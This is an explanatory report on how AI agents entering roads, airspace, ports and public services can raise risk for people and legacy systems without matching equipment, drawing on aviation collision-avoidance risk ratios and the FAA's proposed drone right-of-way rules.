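# AI agents among legacy systems and human operators: compatibility and safety requirements

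## What happens when AI agents join systems built for people

AI agents are AI systems that act in the physical or digital world without a person approving each action. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that, when told to rebook a cancelled flight, searches for a new one, chooses it and pays. Agents increasingly operate on roads, in airspace, in markets, on computer networks and in industrial control systems, where people and older machines have long worked. Apart from whether an agent does its own job well, there is the question of what it should have to do so that people without matching equipment face no greater risk than they did before it arrived.

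### The basic terms

Definitions of "agent" vary between fields. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes systems that plan and act autonomously, sometimes with little or no human oversight, and limits its inquiry to those that can make lasting changes outside themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal, change its environment through tools, and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds. The last requirement suits a catalogue of general-purpose software, but it would exclude a driverless taxi, which does one job and can still hit a cyclist. The broader definition above includes the taxi. Staufer and colleagues also identify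 the difference that matters most to bystanders, which is that an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output.

*Shared infrastructure* is a road, airspace, market, network or control system that several independent parties use at once. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation white paper, divides transport infrastructure into the places where vehicles stop, the paths between them, and the systems that coordinate traffic, such as signals and air traffic control. Many separate public and private bodies run these pieces, so nobody can order every user of a street to upgrade on the same day.

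A *legacy system* is an older system still in service whose designers assumed human users, low volume and known partners. AI agents may break all three assumptions. Public transport has many such systems. gcampoamor (2025) mentions bus dispatch systems from the 1990s and ticketing platforms designed around paper, and claims that AI agents already scrape operators' websites for travel data. The essay also promotes a vendor's software, so the claim about scraping needs some caution.

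An *unequipped party* is a person or system without the device, interface or speed needed to detect an agent, coordinate with it or defend against it. For example, a pedestrian at a crossing carries no transmitter and cannot message the approaching car. NIST's notice includes a question about such parties, covering people who are not using the agent themselves as well as legacy systems and machinery. That question is not among the nine the notice prioritizes for respondents who are short of time.

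In *mixed traffic*, automated, human-operated and legacy participants use the same infrastructure at the same time, as when a robotaxi, a fifteen-year-old hatchback and a bicycle meet at a junction. Joe-Wong (2023), in *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road*, calls the road version "mixed autonomy" and observes that studies of self-driving cars' effect on traffic flow generally leave it out. Mixed traffic differs from what Yu and colleagues call mixed automation, in which a driver and a car share control of one vehicle. Mixed traffic can occur even when every vehicle is either wholly automated or wholly manual.

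### Why mixed traffic lasts for decades

The history of car equipment suggests that AI agents will operate alongside legacy systems and human operators for a long time, so rules for this mixed period probably can't be temporary. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in the United States in model year 1995, and the law has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) forecasts that it will be available on 95% of registered vehicles in 2034, which is 39 years after its introduction and 23 years after the mandate.

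Automatic emergency braking is following much the same path. It arrived in 2006, was on an estimated 28% of registered vehicles in 2023, and should reach 95% by 2045. The projection is based on past sales and scrappage, so a sudden change in either would shift it. In an earlier bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) estimated that legally requiring such features on new cars would bring the 95% mark forward by at most six years.

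The delay comes from how slowly vehicles are scrapped. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), Americans run 289 million light vehicles and scrap 4.5% of them a year, or about 13 million. At that rate, scrapping as many vehicles as are on the road today would take about 22 years.

Cost further slows the replacement of older cars. SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (2026) cites an average US new-car price of $50,000 in late 2025 and reports that the average British car is now nine years and ten months old, up from seven years and five months in 2015. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that critics, including some in Congress, blame safety equipment for higher prices.

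Pedestrians and cyclists will never be automated, so their safety depends partly on what other people's machines can detect. Axios reported that automatic braking worked less well at night in a 2022 assessment. By 2025, night-time detection of pedestrians had improved but still varied considerably between vehicle models. People who fill in benefit claims by hand or book by telephone also depend partly on what other people's machines can handle.

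Car turnover is well documented because states register cars. Comparable figures for old booking software are hard to find, but people keep it for similar reasons. It works, and replacing it costs money and interrupts service.

### Three ways to harm others

Yu and colleagues define harm as realised damage or injury to people or property, but their examples are broader, ranging from crashing to blocking traffic. The broader reading is more useful here because an agent can leave other people worse off in three ways, only one of which involves a mistake by the agent.

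The most obvious kind of harm is a direct collision or error, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian or a software agent canceling the wrong order. Such harm usually has a time, a place and an identifiable victim, so it is the easiest kind to investigate and the natural one for developers to test for.

An agent can also cause harm indirectly, by provoking a dangerous reaction from someone else. Suppose an automated car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist. A count of the automated car's own collisions would leave out this crash. Designers of airborne collision avoidance systems, the cockpit equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend, have had to account for accidents that the equipment itself triggers.

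Institutions also react, but more slowly. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because so many were machine-written (Schneier on Security, *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, 2026). Until it reopened, writers who had never used AI could not submit either. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) finds that the quickest defences against a surge of AI-assisted requests are measures that add friction, such as fees, and that these often make public services harder for everyone to reach. Australia's government, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

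That surge is the remaining kind of harm, a load or delay. Each request may be lawful and correct, but together they cause the harm. Schmitz and colleagues use "agentic flooding" for an increase in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Volume and complexity need different remedies, because a limit on requests per person does little about a complaint letter that has grown from two pages to forty.

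The three researchers screened 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which an official or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. Officials did so in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute most of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The researchers say their method supports no causal or numerical claim about AI's share. In almost every case, people generated text with a language model and did the rest by hand, and there was not yet evidence of agents navigating government websites alone. The dataset is therefore better evidence about the effects of easier writing than about those of full agents. It is reasonable to infer that removing the remaining manual steps would raise demand again, since an app for reporting municipal problems in Boston raised reports by 33% without any AI agent.

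Load is the hardest of the three to hold anyone responsible for. No single request causes the harm, and the person harmed, such as a claimant whose hearing is delayed by four months, may never deal with an agent.

### What older systems take for granted

Correct requests from AI agents can overwhelm a service that has run for thirty years, mostly because its designers could leave out protections that its human users already provided.

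Schneier on Security points out that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much people submitted. Writing a complaint took an evening, so few people wrote ten. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate burdensome procedures, or deliberately keep them, because they reduce the number of claims. The effort of writing also kept serial litigants rare enough for courts to handle them one at a time.

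Systems built for people also relied on human judgement to catch mistakes. A clerk who means to order 4 containers and types 400 will probably notice, and if she doesn't, the clerk who receives the order may call her to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* observes that many traffic and safety standards likewise developed around human-driven vehicles. Yu and colleagues describe human operators as central to dealing with hazards, and fully automated systems as less resilient when something unexpected happens. They were writing about transport in 2024, and a current software agent may well query an order for 400 containers. But if it doesn't, an old booking system may have no check of its own, because its designers assumed that a person had already looked at the order.

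These systems also had few users. When a dozen firms share a system and have one another's telephone numbers, strict identity checks and usage limits seem like a needless expense. But a firm can run many copies of a software agent, so the same dozen firms can open hundreds of simultaneous connections.

Nobody had to build these protections, so they seldom appear in a specification, which makes them easy to lose. An engineer can confirm that a new agent meets every written rule of the old system and still miss that the agent has removed the conditions that made those rules sufficient.

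### A port with five new agents

A hypothetical freight port takes bookings through a 1990s system that can handle 120 requests a minute. Clerks send it a total of 30 a minute, so it has always had spare capacity. A human crane dispatcher reads the bookings and decides which container moves next. Five forwarding firms, which arrange transport for other companies' goods, now each connect an AI agent to the system.

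The system can clear 120 requests a minute, and the clerks send 30. That leaves 90, or 18 for each of the five firms' agents. If each agent sends 20, the total is 5 × 20 + 30 = 130 requests a minute, 10 more than the system can clear. If the system queues the excess and works in order of arrival, 600 requests are waiting after an hour, and a clerk's next request takes 600 ÷ 120 = 5 minutes to reach the front. There was no queue before the agents joined, yet every agent has behaved correctly and exceeded an equal share by only two requests a minute.

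The other harms can also happen at the port. An agent might book a container of chemicals into a bay meant for food. Or several agents might cancel and rebook within seconds of a weather warning, each for good reason, and the dispatcher, rushing to redo the crane sequence, might send a load over a lane where people are working. The clerks and the dispatcher are the unequipped parties because they can't see the agents' plans or work at their speed.

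If the port places a requirement on the five firms, it has to decide whom the requirement should make safer. An average over all users could improve because the forwarders save time, even as the dispatcher's job becomes more dangerous. The port also has to choose a comparison, such as its own operations last year or the same bookings handled by a competent clerk. Some automated-driving rules similarly use a careful human driver as the standard. Then it has to decide who bears the burden. The port could buy a new system, the clerks' employers could buy their own agents, or the forwarders could slow theirs down. Finally, the firms must demonstrate compliance to someone who can verify it. There is little public safety information to start from. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of 240 entries covering their 30 agents, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent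 itself.

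## The requirement to add no risk, and how aviation measures it

Under a no-added-risk requirement, a newcomer must not make any existing group of users less safe than before. Aviation has measured this for decades, because airlines began flying with collision avoidance systems in 1990 alongside aircraft that had none. Those systems are now the older equipment that the requirement protects. When a US standards committee worked out how drones could carry their own detection systems, one of its two main goals was to preserve the safety performance of the existing cockpit system, according to Rorie and Fern's *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*.

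That existing system is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, and its designated successor is ACAS X. Neither is an AI agent in the sense used here, since a pilot carries out each manoeuvre. But engineers have long counted both the accidents such equipment prevents and those it causes, and most of their method also applies to agents.

### How TCAS II and ACAS X advise a pilot

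TCAS II transmits a radio interrogation once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft automatically reply, usually including their altitude. The system calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. It uses successive replies to estimate how soon each aircraft will be at its closest.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS II warns pilots in two stages. When a predicted collision is 20 to 48 seconds away, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. At 15 to 35 seconds they receive a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. To choose the instruction, TCAS II projects one climb and one descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react and the other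 aircraft continues in a straight line. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that still leaves enough room. It never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise.

If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two systems exchange messages so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. If both systems select a climb at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its advisory and the other reverses its own.

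ACAS X keeps the coordination messages and the cockpit displays but replaces the rules for choosing an advisory. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, explain the replacement, which came out of Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre at MIT. They describe an encounter by five quantities: the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left, and the advisory now on display. Then they give each undesirable event a cost. A near mid-air collision costs 1, an alert 0.0025 and a reversed advisory 0.008. A computer works out in advance the lowest expected cost from every situation:

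J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J_(k−1)(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an advisory, C is its immediate cost, and T is the probability that the advisory leads to situation s′. J_(k−1) is the lowest expected cost over the steps that remain after this one, and the sum runs over every possible s′. The best advisory is the one with the lowest total of immediate cost and expected later cost.

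The answers fill a table covering 15 million situations, which the onboard equipment checks every second. In an example from *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), issuing no alert has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off a penalty of 0.1, so the system instructs the pilot to level off. The penalties also make explicit a trade-off that is hard to see in TCAS II's hundreds of pages of rules. One near mid-air collision counts as much as 400 alerts (1 ÷ 0.0025), a figure the engineers reached by repeated tuning.

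The airliner version, ACAS Xa, has been an accepted alternative to TCAS II since November 2022, under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. European approval followed in March 2025, according to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*.

### When the other aircraft lacks the equipment

Many light aircraft carry a transponder that reports altitude but no collision avoidance system. TCAS II can track such an aircraft and advise its own pilot, but the other pilot gets no instruction and may do anything. Near Boston in April 2005, a pilot followed an advisory to descend just as the pilot of an aircraft without TCAS also began descending, presumably after seeing the first aircraft and trying to avoid it. The aircraft came within 0.3 nautical miles and 100 feet of each other. TCAS II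 eventually reversed its advisory to a climb, but the aircraft were already passing.

Some older transponders don't report altitude, and TCAS II can't issue an advisory against an aircraft that has one. It also can't detect aircraft with no working transponder, including some gliders and ultralights. Kuchar and Drumm note that pilots must avoid these by eye. Rorie and Fern point out that TCAS II may advise a climb or descent straight towards an aircraft it can't detect. Two airliners avoiding each other could therefore put a glider pilot in danger that she would not have faced if neither airliner had TCAS II.

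### The risk ratio

Engineers usually measure a system's effect on safety by its *risk ratio*, the probability of an accident with the system in use divided by the probability without it. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer. Because collisions are rare, engineers instead count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

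The risk ratio has two parts. *Unresolved risk* comes from accidents that would have happened without the system and that it fails to prevent. *Induced risk* comes from accidents that happen only because the system acted. For example, a set of encounters might produce 100 collisions without the system. With it, 8 of those collisions still happen, and 4 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is (8 + 4) ÷ 100 = 0.12, of which 0.08 is unresolved and 0.04 is induced.

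A system with 2 unresolved collisions and 10 induced ones would also score 0.12. Most people would feel differently about it, though, because 10 of its 12 collisions would involve people who were in no danger until the equipment intervened. The single figure doesn't show who those people are, either.

### What ICAO asks for

The ICAO standard for these systems, Annex 10, Volume IV, addresses part of that problem by setting separate risk-ratio limits for different *intruders* (the other aircraft). One limit applies when the intruder has no collision avoidance system, another when it has one but its pilot doesn't respond, and a third when its pilot does respond. The limits cover the logic that selects advisories, so a collision that a pilot avoids because the traffic display prompted a look out of the window doesn't count toward meeting them.

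In Lincoln Laboratory simulations of European traffic, Kuchar and Drumm report a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond, and 0.23 when one pilot doesn't. There is good reason to keep these cases separate, because a designer who could average them would have little incentive to work on the harder one, in which a pilot doesn't respond. That happened at Überlingen in 2002, when one crew followed a controller instead of its TCAS advisory and 71 people died.

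Even so, the categories don't cover every aircraft. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) give the standard's definition of an intruder as an aircraft that has a transponder and that the system is already tracking. An "unequipped intruder" is therefore a light aircraft with a transponder. A glider without a transponder isn't an intruder, so a system could meet every limit without anyone measuring the risk to glider pilots.

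The standard separately requires compatibility with air traffic management. This covers *nuisance alerts*, which are advisories in encounters that were already safe, and *deviations*, in which an advisory takes an aircraft off the path its controller cleared. Without this requirement, a designer could improve the risk ratio by making the system alert more often. Michael Castle, an engineer on ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration, told a safety forum that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory keep every aircraft apart. Rosenkrans, who reports the remark, adds that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts involve aircraft that are deliberately and safely separated.

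Nuisance alerts can lead to accidents. Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, or one every 116 flight hours. Of the pilots told to climb, only 13% did so as promptly and as strongly as TCAS II assumes, and 24% moved the opposite way. Some of that 24% probably did so because they could see the other aircraft and judged, perhaps correctly, that the advisory was unnecessary. Kuchar and Drumm warn that false alarms can lead pilots to ignore the system, and its risk ratio depends heavily on pilots obeying it.

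### How simulation produces the ratio

The ratios come from simulation, because nobody can fly the same encounter both with and without the collision avoidance system. Engineers collect thousands of hours of radar data and pick out the occasions when aircraft came close. They build a statistical model from the speeds, angles and climb rates, and draw new encounters from it at random. A computer runs each encounter twice from identical starting conditions, once with the system and once without. A near mid-air collision that occurs in both runs is called unresolved, and one that occurs only in the run with the system is called induced.

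A separate calculation covers rarer complications, such as a transponder that stops reporting altitude, and weights each kind of failure by its likelihood. Lincoln Laboratory's simulator ran the certified TCAS software itself and could simulate a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

The simulated pilot is the weak point in these simulations because the standard model responds to a first advisory after five seconds with a fixed acceleration, and most pilots around Boston did not respond that way. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve let pilot behaviour and sensor errors vary within each encounter. Differences between pilots affected safety far more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa, and conventional methods often gave lower estimates of near mid-air collisions than the fuller model.

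Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, also points out that designers tune a system with the same kind of simulation later used to evaluate it. A wrong assumption in the model can therefore end up in both the system and its test, which is why he wants certifying authorities to use sufficiently independent methods. This applies at least as strongly to a software agent whose developer trained and tested it in one simulated environment.

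### What Lincoln Laboratory found

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 two-aircraft encounters modelled on US traffic, running each one twice so that each aircraft had priority once. They also simulated 500,000 three-aircraft encounters with various combinations of equipment.

| Simulated encounter | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Two equipped aircraft, both pilots respond | 0.0088 | 0.0033 |
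| Two equipped aircraft, one pilot does not respond | 0.051 to 0.074 | 0.029 to 0.038 |
| One equipped aircraft, two unequipped | 0.130 | 0.104 |
| Two equipped aircraft, one unequipped | 0.117 | 0.106 |

Comparing the columns is more reliable than comparing the rows, because the three-aircraft ratios include only near mid-air collisions that involve an equipped aircraft. As before, an "unequipped" aircraft still has a transponder.

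When one aircraft had ACAS X and the other TCAS, the ratio was 0.0029 or 0.0037, depending on which had priority. Both figures are far better than the ratio for two TCAS aircraft. An airline that kept TCAS would thus have become safer when others upgraded, which exceeds the requirement to add no risk.

That result depended on ACAS X using the old system's messages. When the researchers let two ACAS X aircraft choose advisories without coordinating, the risk ratio rose to 0.049, more than five times the figure for two TCAS aircraft. The newer logic was better in every respect they measured, but without a shared protocol it would have been less safe than TCAS.

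The last row of the table is the least favourable to ACAS X. In a million of those encounters, TCAS would allow about 1,950 near mid-air collisions, 217 of them induced. ACAS X would allow about 1,770, but 311 of them would be induced, 43% more than with TCAS. Often an ACAS X aircraft moved towards the unequipped aircraft while avoiding the other equipped one. In many cases ACAS X instructed the pilot to level off, which would have worked if the third aircraft had also been equipped.

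Near mid-air collisions fell for each of the two equipped aircraft. Asmar and Kochenderfer give no equivalent figure for the third, although that figure matters most for a no-added-risk requirement. It therefore remains open whether the third aircraft's pilot was better or worse off overall.

Later estimates of the benefit are more modest. The Lincoln figures for two equipped aircraft imply 63% less risk than with TCAS. Castle's 2014 prototype results implied a cut of 40 to 60%, while ICAO put the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20%. These estimates don't contradict one another, because they are based on different encounters and different versions of the design. But a risk ratio means little without the assumptions about traffic and pilots used to calculate it.

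### How an average hides a group

Suppose a million encounters occur on some shared infrastructure. In 80% of them both parties are equipped, and in 20% at least one is not. Before the new system arrives, each kind of encounter produces 10 accidents per million, so the equipped encounters account for 8 accidents and the mixed ones for 2.

The new system has a risk ratio of 0.1 in equipped encounters, where accidents fall from 8 to 0.8, and 1.5 in mixed ones, where they rise from 2 to 3. The total drops from 10 to 3.8, an overall risk ratio of 0.38. A regulator looking only at the overall ratio would approve the system, even though people without equipment would have 50% more accidents than before.

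The risk to unequipped aircraft could be much higher without the total showing it. Equipped encounters produce 0.8 accidents, so mixed encounters could produce up to 9.2, a risk ratio of 4.6, before the overall figure returned to 10. If most of the unequipped aircraft were then equipped and mixed encounters shrank to 5% of the total, equipped encounters would produce 0.95 accidents. Mixed encounters, which would have produced 0.5 accidents originally, could then reach a risk ratio of about 18 before the overall figure returned to 10. An overall average therefore protects unequipped aircraft less as their number falls.

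### Three versions of the rule

"No added risk" could mean at least three things. A *total-risk rule* requires only that accidents fall overall. A *group rule* requires that no identifiable group ends up at higher risk than before. An *individual rule* requires that no person does. The system just described passes the total-risk rule and fails the other two.

A system can also meet the group rule but fail the individual one. Equipped pilots gain as a group, but one who flies from an airfield full of unequipped aircraft may not. If a share p of her encounters are mixed, her own risk ratio is 0.1 × (1 − p) + 1.5 × p, which passes 1 when p is about 64%. Above that share, she is less safe than before anyone had the equipment.

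The hypothetical freight port, with its five booking agents, is a harder case for each rule. Suppose 10 people were injured there in a typical year before the agents came, 8 of them truck drivers waiting in the yard and 2 of them ground crew working near the crane. The agents spread out the trucks' arrivals, and injuries to drivers fall to 3. But they also rush the crane dispatcher when they rebook after weather warnings, and injuries to the crew rise to 3.

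Injuries have fallen from 10 to 6, so the port satisfies the total-risk rule, but it fails the group rule because crew injuries have risen. Suppose the port then makes the agents wait ten minutes after a weather warning before rebooking. This gives the dispatcher time to plan, and crew injuries fall back to 2. Driver injuries rise to 4 because the yard is a little less efficient. The total is still 6, and neither group is now worse off than it was originally.

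The individual rule is stricter. Before the agents were introduced, the day crew and the night crew each averaged one injury a year. If most of the rebooking happens at night, the day crew might now average one every two years and the night crew three every two years. The total is unchanged, but each member of the night crew is at greater risk. The port could treat the shifts as separate groups, and probably should, but the same problem could arise between two lanes on the same shift, so somebody has to decide how finely to divide the workers. The obvious first step is to group people by equipment, as the ICAO limits do, because people without it are exposed to the newcomer.

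Checking even the group rule by counting injuries would be slow, because a crew that averages two a year will have three or more in about one year out of three by chance alone, if the injuries are independent. The port would do better to copy aviation and count near misses, such as loads that pass over an occupied lane. It could replay last year's bookings with and without the agents and see which near misses appear only with them.

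The replay would still need a model of how the dispatcher behaves under pressure, and records from a calm year contain little evidence of that. Drone designers had a similar problem. Stroeve notes that they lacked radar data on drones, so they tested the drone version of ACAS X on encounters modelled on crewed aircraft.

None of these figures covers the clerks, because nobody is hurt when the agents' traffic makes a clerk wait five minutes for a booking. To protect the clerks, the port would need something like ICAO's separate compatibility requirement, perhaps a cap on each agent's requests or on bookings it makes and soon cancels.

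### Would a strict rule block systems that save lives?

The main objection to a strict rule is that it would keep out systems that save many more people than they harm. Kuchar and Drumm estimate that without TCAS, Europe could expect a mid-air collision about every three years. TCAS also causes some collisions. A rule that nobody may ever die because of a new system would have forced regulators to reject TCAS, and more people would have died.

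That is a strong argument against an individual rule based on outcomes, because every induced accident leaves someone worse off, and no system that acts in the world can promise never to cause one. The argument is much weaker against an individual rule based on risk beforehand. In the example with a risk ratio of 0.12, the people in the four induced collisions were unlucky, but if everyone on board those flights faced the same ratio, they had all set out with 88% less risk than before. A group rule permits induced accidents as long as they don't outnumber the accidents prevented within the same group.

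Another reply is that a failed test often leads to a better design. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that ACAS X sometimes told a pilot to level off at nearly the same altitude as an unequipped aircraft. When they blocked that advisory within 150 feet of an unequipped aircraft, the risk ratio in tests with one equipped and two unequipped aircraft fell from 0.072 to 0.041. (These runs were separate from the ones in the table.) The ratio for encounters between equipped aircraft stayed the same, so testing only those encounters would have given no reason to make the change. Operators can also switch a system off where it does harm. For example, TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, partly to avoid conflicts with terrain.

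Redesign takes time, however, and people can die in the meantime. The Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and the ICAO standard took effect thirteen years later. The wait was tolerable because TCAS II was already protecting the same aircraft. Each year of delay for further testing does more harm when there is no earlier system to rely on.

These replies won't resolve every case. In the worked example, if no redesign could bring the mixed encounters back down to 2 accidents, refusing the system would spare the unequipped parties one accident per million encounters but mean 6.2 more accidents overall. A regulator might reasonably refuse to accept that. But approving the system on its average alone would make the unequipped parties bear a risk that brings them no benefit and that they had no part in deciding. The equipped parties, who avoid 7.2 accidents,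 could be asked to give up some of that gain by flying elsewhere, accepting a less efficient setting, or paying for the other side's transponders. The group rule at least requires the regulator to ask them before approval, which a total-risk rule does not.

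## Who has to adapt: the newcomer or those already there

A regulator who finds that a new system would endanger glider pilots has to get someone to adapt. The system's operator could fit sensors that detect gliders, or the glider pilots could carry transmitters. Either might satisfy the no-added-risk requirement, but the choice affects who pays and who is in danger when the equipment fails.

The usual argument for making the newcomer adapt has three premises: the newcomer creates encounters that didn't happen before, the people already there are acting lawfully and can't see or avoid it, and it can prevent the harm more cheaply than they can. All three are in dispute in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed putting part of the burden of avoiding drones on existing pilots.

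### What Part 108 would change

Small drones in the United States currently give way to all other aircraft, and their operators must keep them in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying at or below 400 feet for jobs such as delivering packages, surveying land and treating crops.

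Much of the dispute concerns ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft

- broadcasts its position, through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
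- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over land in the most densely populated of five categories.

A helicopter with ADS-B Out would therefore keep the right of way almost everywhere, but a crop duster without it would have to give way to a delivery drone crossing the same field.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but decided this was "not tenable" because of the cost, in a passage quoted by AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. Instead, it planned to define a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the densest areas. The agency singled out the airspace around busy airports because more crewed aircraft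 fly low there, so it expected more collisions.

### Does the newcomer create the risk?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argues that both sides contribute to this kind of harm. His example is a London confectioner who had used noisy mortars for more than 26 years when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen wall. The doctor sued and won. The noise had bothered nobody in that spot before the doctor built the room, so the harm required both men. Likewise, a collision between a drone and a glider requires both aircraft, and keeping either one on the ground would prevent it.

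Coase also argues that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on the same precaution whichever of them had the legal right, because the side with more to lose would pay the other to take it, and the law would only determine who paid. But a balloonist can't negotiate with an approaching drone, and thousands of pilots can't make contracts in advance with every delivery company. In practice, the rule about who gives way largely determines which precautions each side takes.

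This weakens the first premise. The drone created the encounter in the sense that there was no such encounter last year, but concluding that its operator should pay also requires judging that people's existing level of safety deserves protection. There is a decent case for protecting it, since pilots bought their aircraft and learned to fly under the old rules, while a delivery company can still account for the cost of avoiding them before it launches.

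Protection for those already there can't be unlimited, though, or whoever came first could decide what everyone else did. Such protection can also preserve dangerous work. An FAA advisory committee, the UAS BVLOS ARC (2022), argued that drones would replace riskier operations. If a drone inspects a power line in place of a helicopter, the helicopter's crew avoids a hazardous flight. But under a group rule, that benefit wouldn't justify adding to a nearby balloonist's risk.

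### Lawful, but unable to see it

Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece in favour of the change, points out that most crewed aircraft may not fly below 500 feet except near an airport, but the dispute is mostly about the exceptions. People interviewed for *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, mentioned helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters that often fly that low.

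The advisory committee said that very few private and other non-airline flights use the airspace in question. In comments to the FAA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) calls this demonstrably inaccurate and lists emergency services, infrastructure inspection, seaplanes and backcountry flying among the uses. Even if the committee is right, a small number of flights limits the total number of collisions but does little to reduce the risk to a crop-duster pilot who spends every working day below 500 feet.

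The evidence that pilots often fail to see small drones is stronger, and both sides cite it. In an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University experiment that the committee describes, pilots approaching to land spotted a small drone on 12 of 40 chances. They saw 9 of 18 moving drones and 3 of 22 stationary ones. AOPA cites an earlier Embry-Riddle analysis that put the probability of seeing a hobbyist-sized drone well under 10%.

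The committee concluded that looking out of the window contributes little to safety. It estimated that a typical cockpit gives a view of about 25% of the surrounding airspace and that a pilot notices about 70% of the aircraft in view, which means a pilot would notice only 17.5% of surrounding aircraft. This calculation assumes that danger is equally likely from every direction, but a plane flying at 100 knots will nearly always meet a hovering drone from ahead, where the pilot can look. The 70% figure also comes from research on crewed aircraft, which are much easier to see than drones.

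Still, the committee is right that human eyesight is a poor safeguard, which is a reason to improve detection equipment rather than to make a pilot who has only her eyesight give way.

Suppose that drones and crewed aircraft are on a collision course 100 times, and 80 of the aircraft broadcast their positions. If drones avoid 95% of those, 4 encounters remain unresolved. In the other 20, the pilot has to see the drone. If pilots do so 30% of the time, as in the experiment, they miss it 14 times. The silent aircraft, one-fifth of the total, would then account for 14 of the 18 unresolved encounters. If the drones also had cameras that detected and avoided 80% of the silent aircraft, those 14 encounters would fall to 2.8, assuming that cameras and pilots miss independently.

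### Who can avoid the harm at least cost?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argues that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. He and Jon Hirschoff reformulate the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), where they look for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

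Avoiding a collision involves detecting the other aircraft and then moving out of its way, and the aircraft that can do one more easily may not be the one that can do the other more easily. The newcomer is better placed to move. Many drones can stop, hover or turn sharply, and small ones have nobody on board, while a balloon can barely steer. AOPA objects that the proposal would replace a long-standing order of priority based on manoeuvrability with one based on equipment. ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021), university research for the FAA, found that the existing priority rules can apply to drones but need updating because they assume that pilots can see one another.

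Responsibility for detection is harder to assign. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and the FAA has approved each of them for at least one operator. But most of the agency's more than 1,000 waivers rely on receiving ADS-B broadcasts. Some people GAO interviewed said that combining technologies could be safer but would add weight, which also affects safety.

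Which side is cheaper to equip also depends on how many machines each has. AOPA estimates that at least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system and so can't carry standard ADS-B Out. The FAA forecasts 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029. If every drone needed a sensor, there would be about 69 sensors for each of those aircraft, so equipping the aircraft would be cheaper unless a transmitter cost more than 69 times as much as a sensor. If only the 5% of drones assumed to fly beyond sight needed sensors, the ratio would be about 3.5. Both ratios are rough because other aircraft also lack transmitters and one ground radar can serve many drones.

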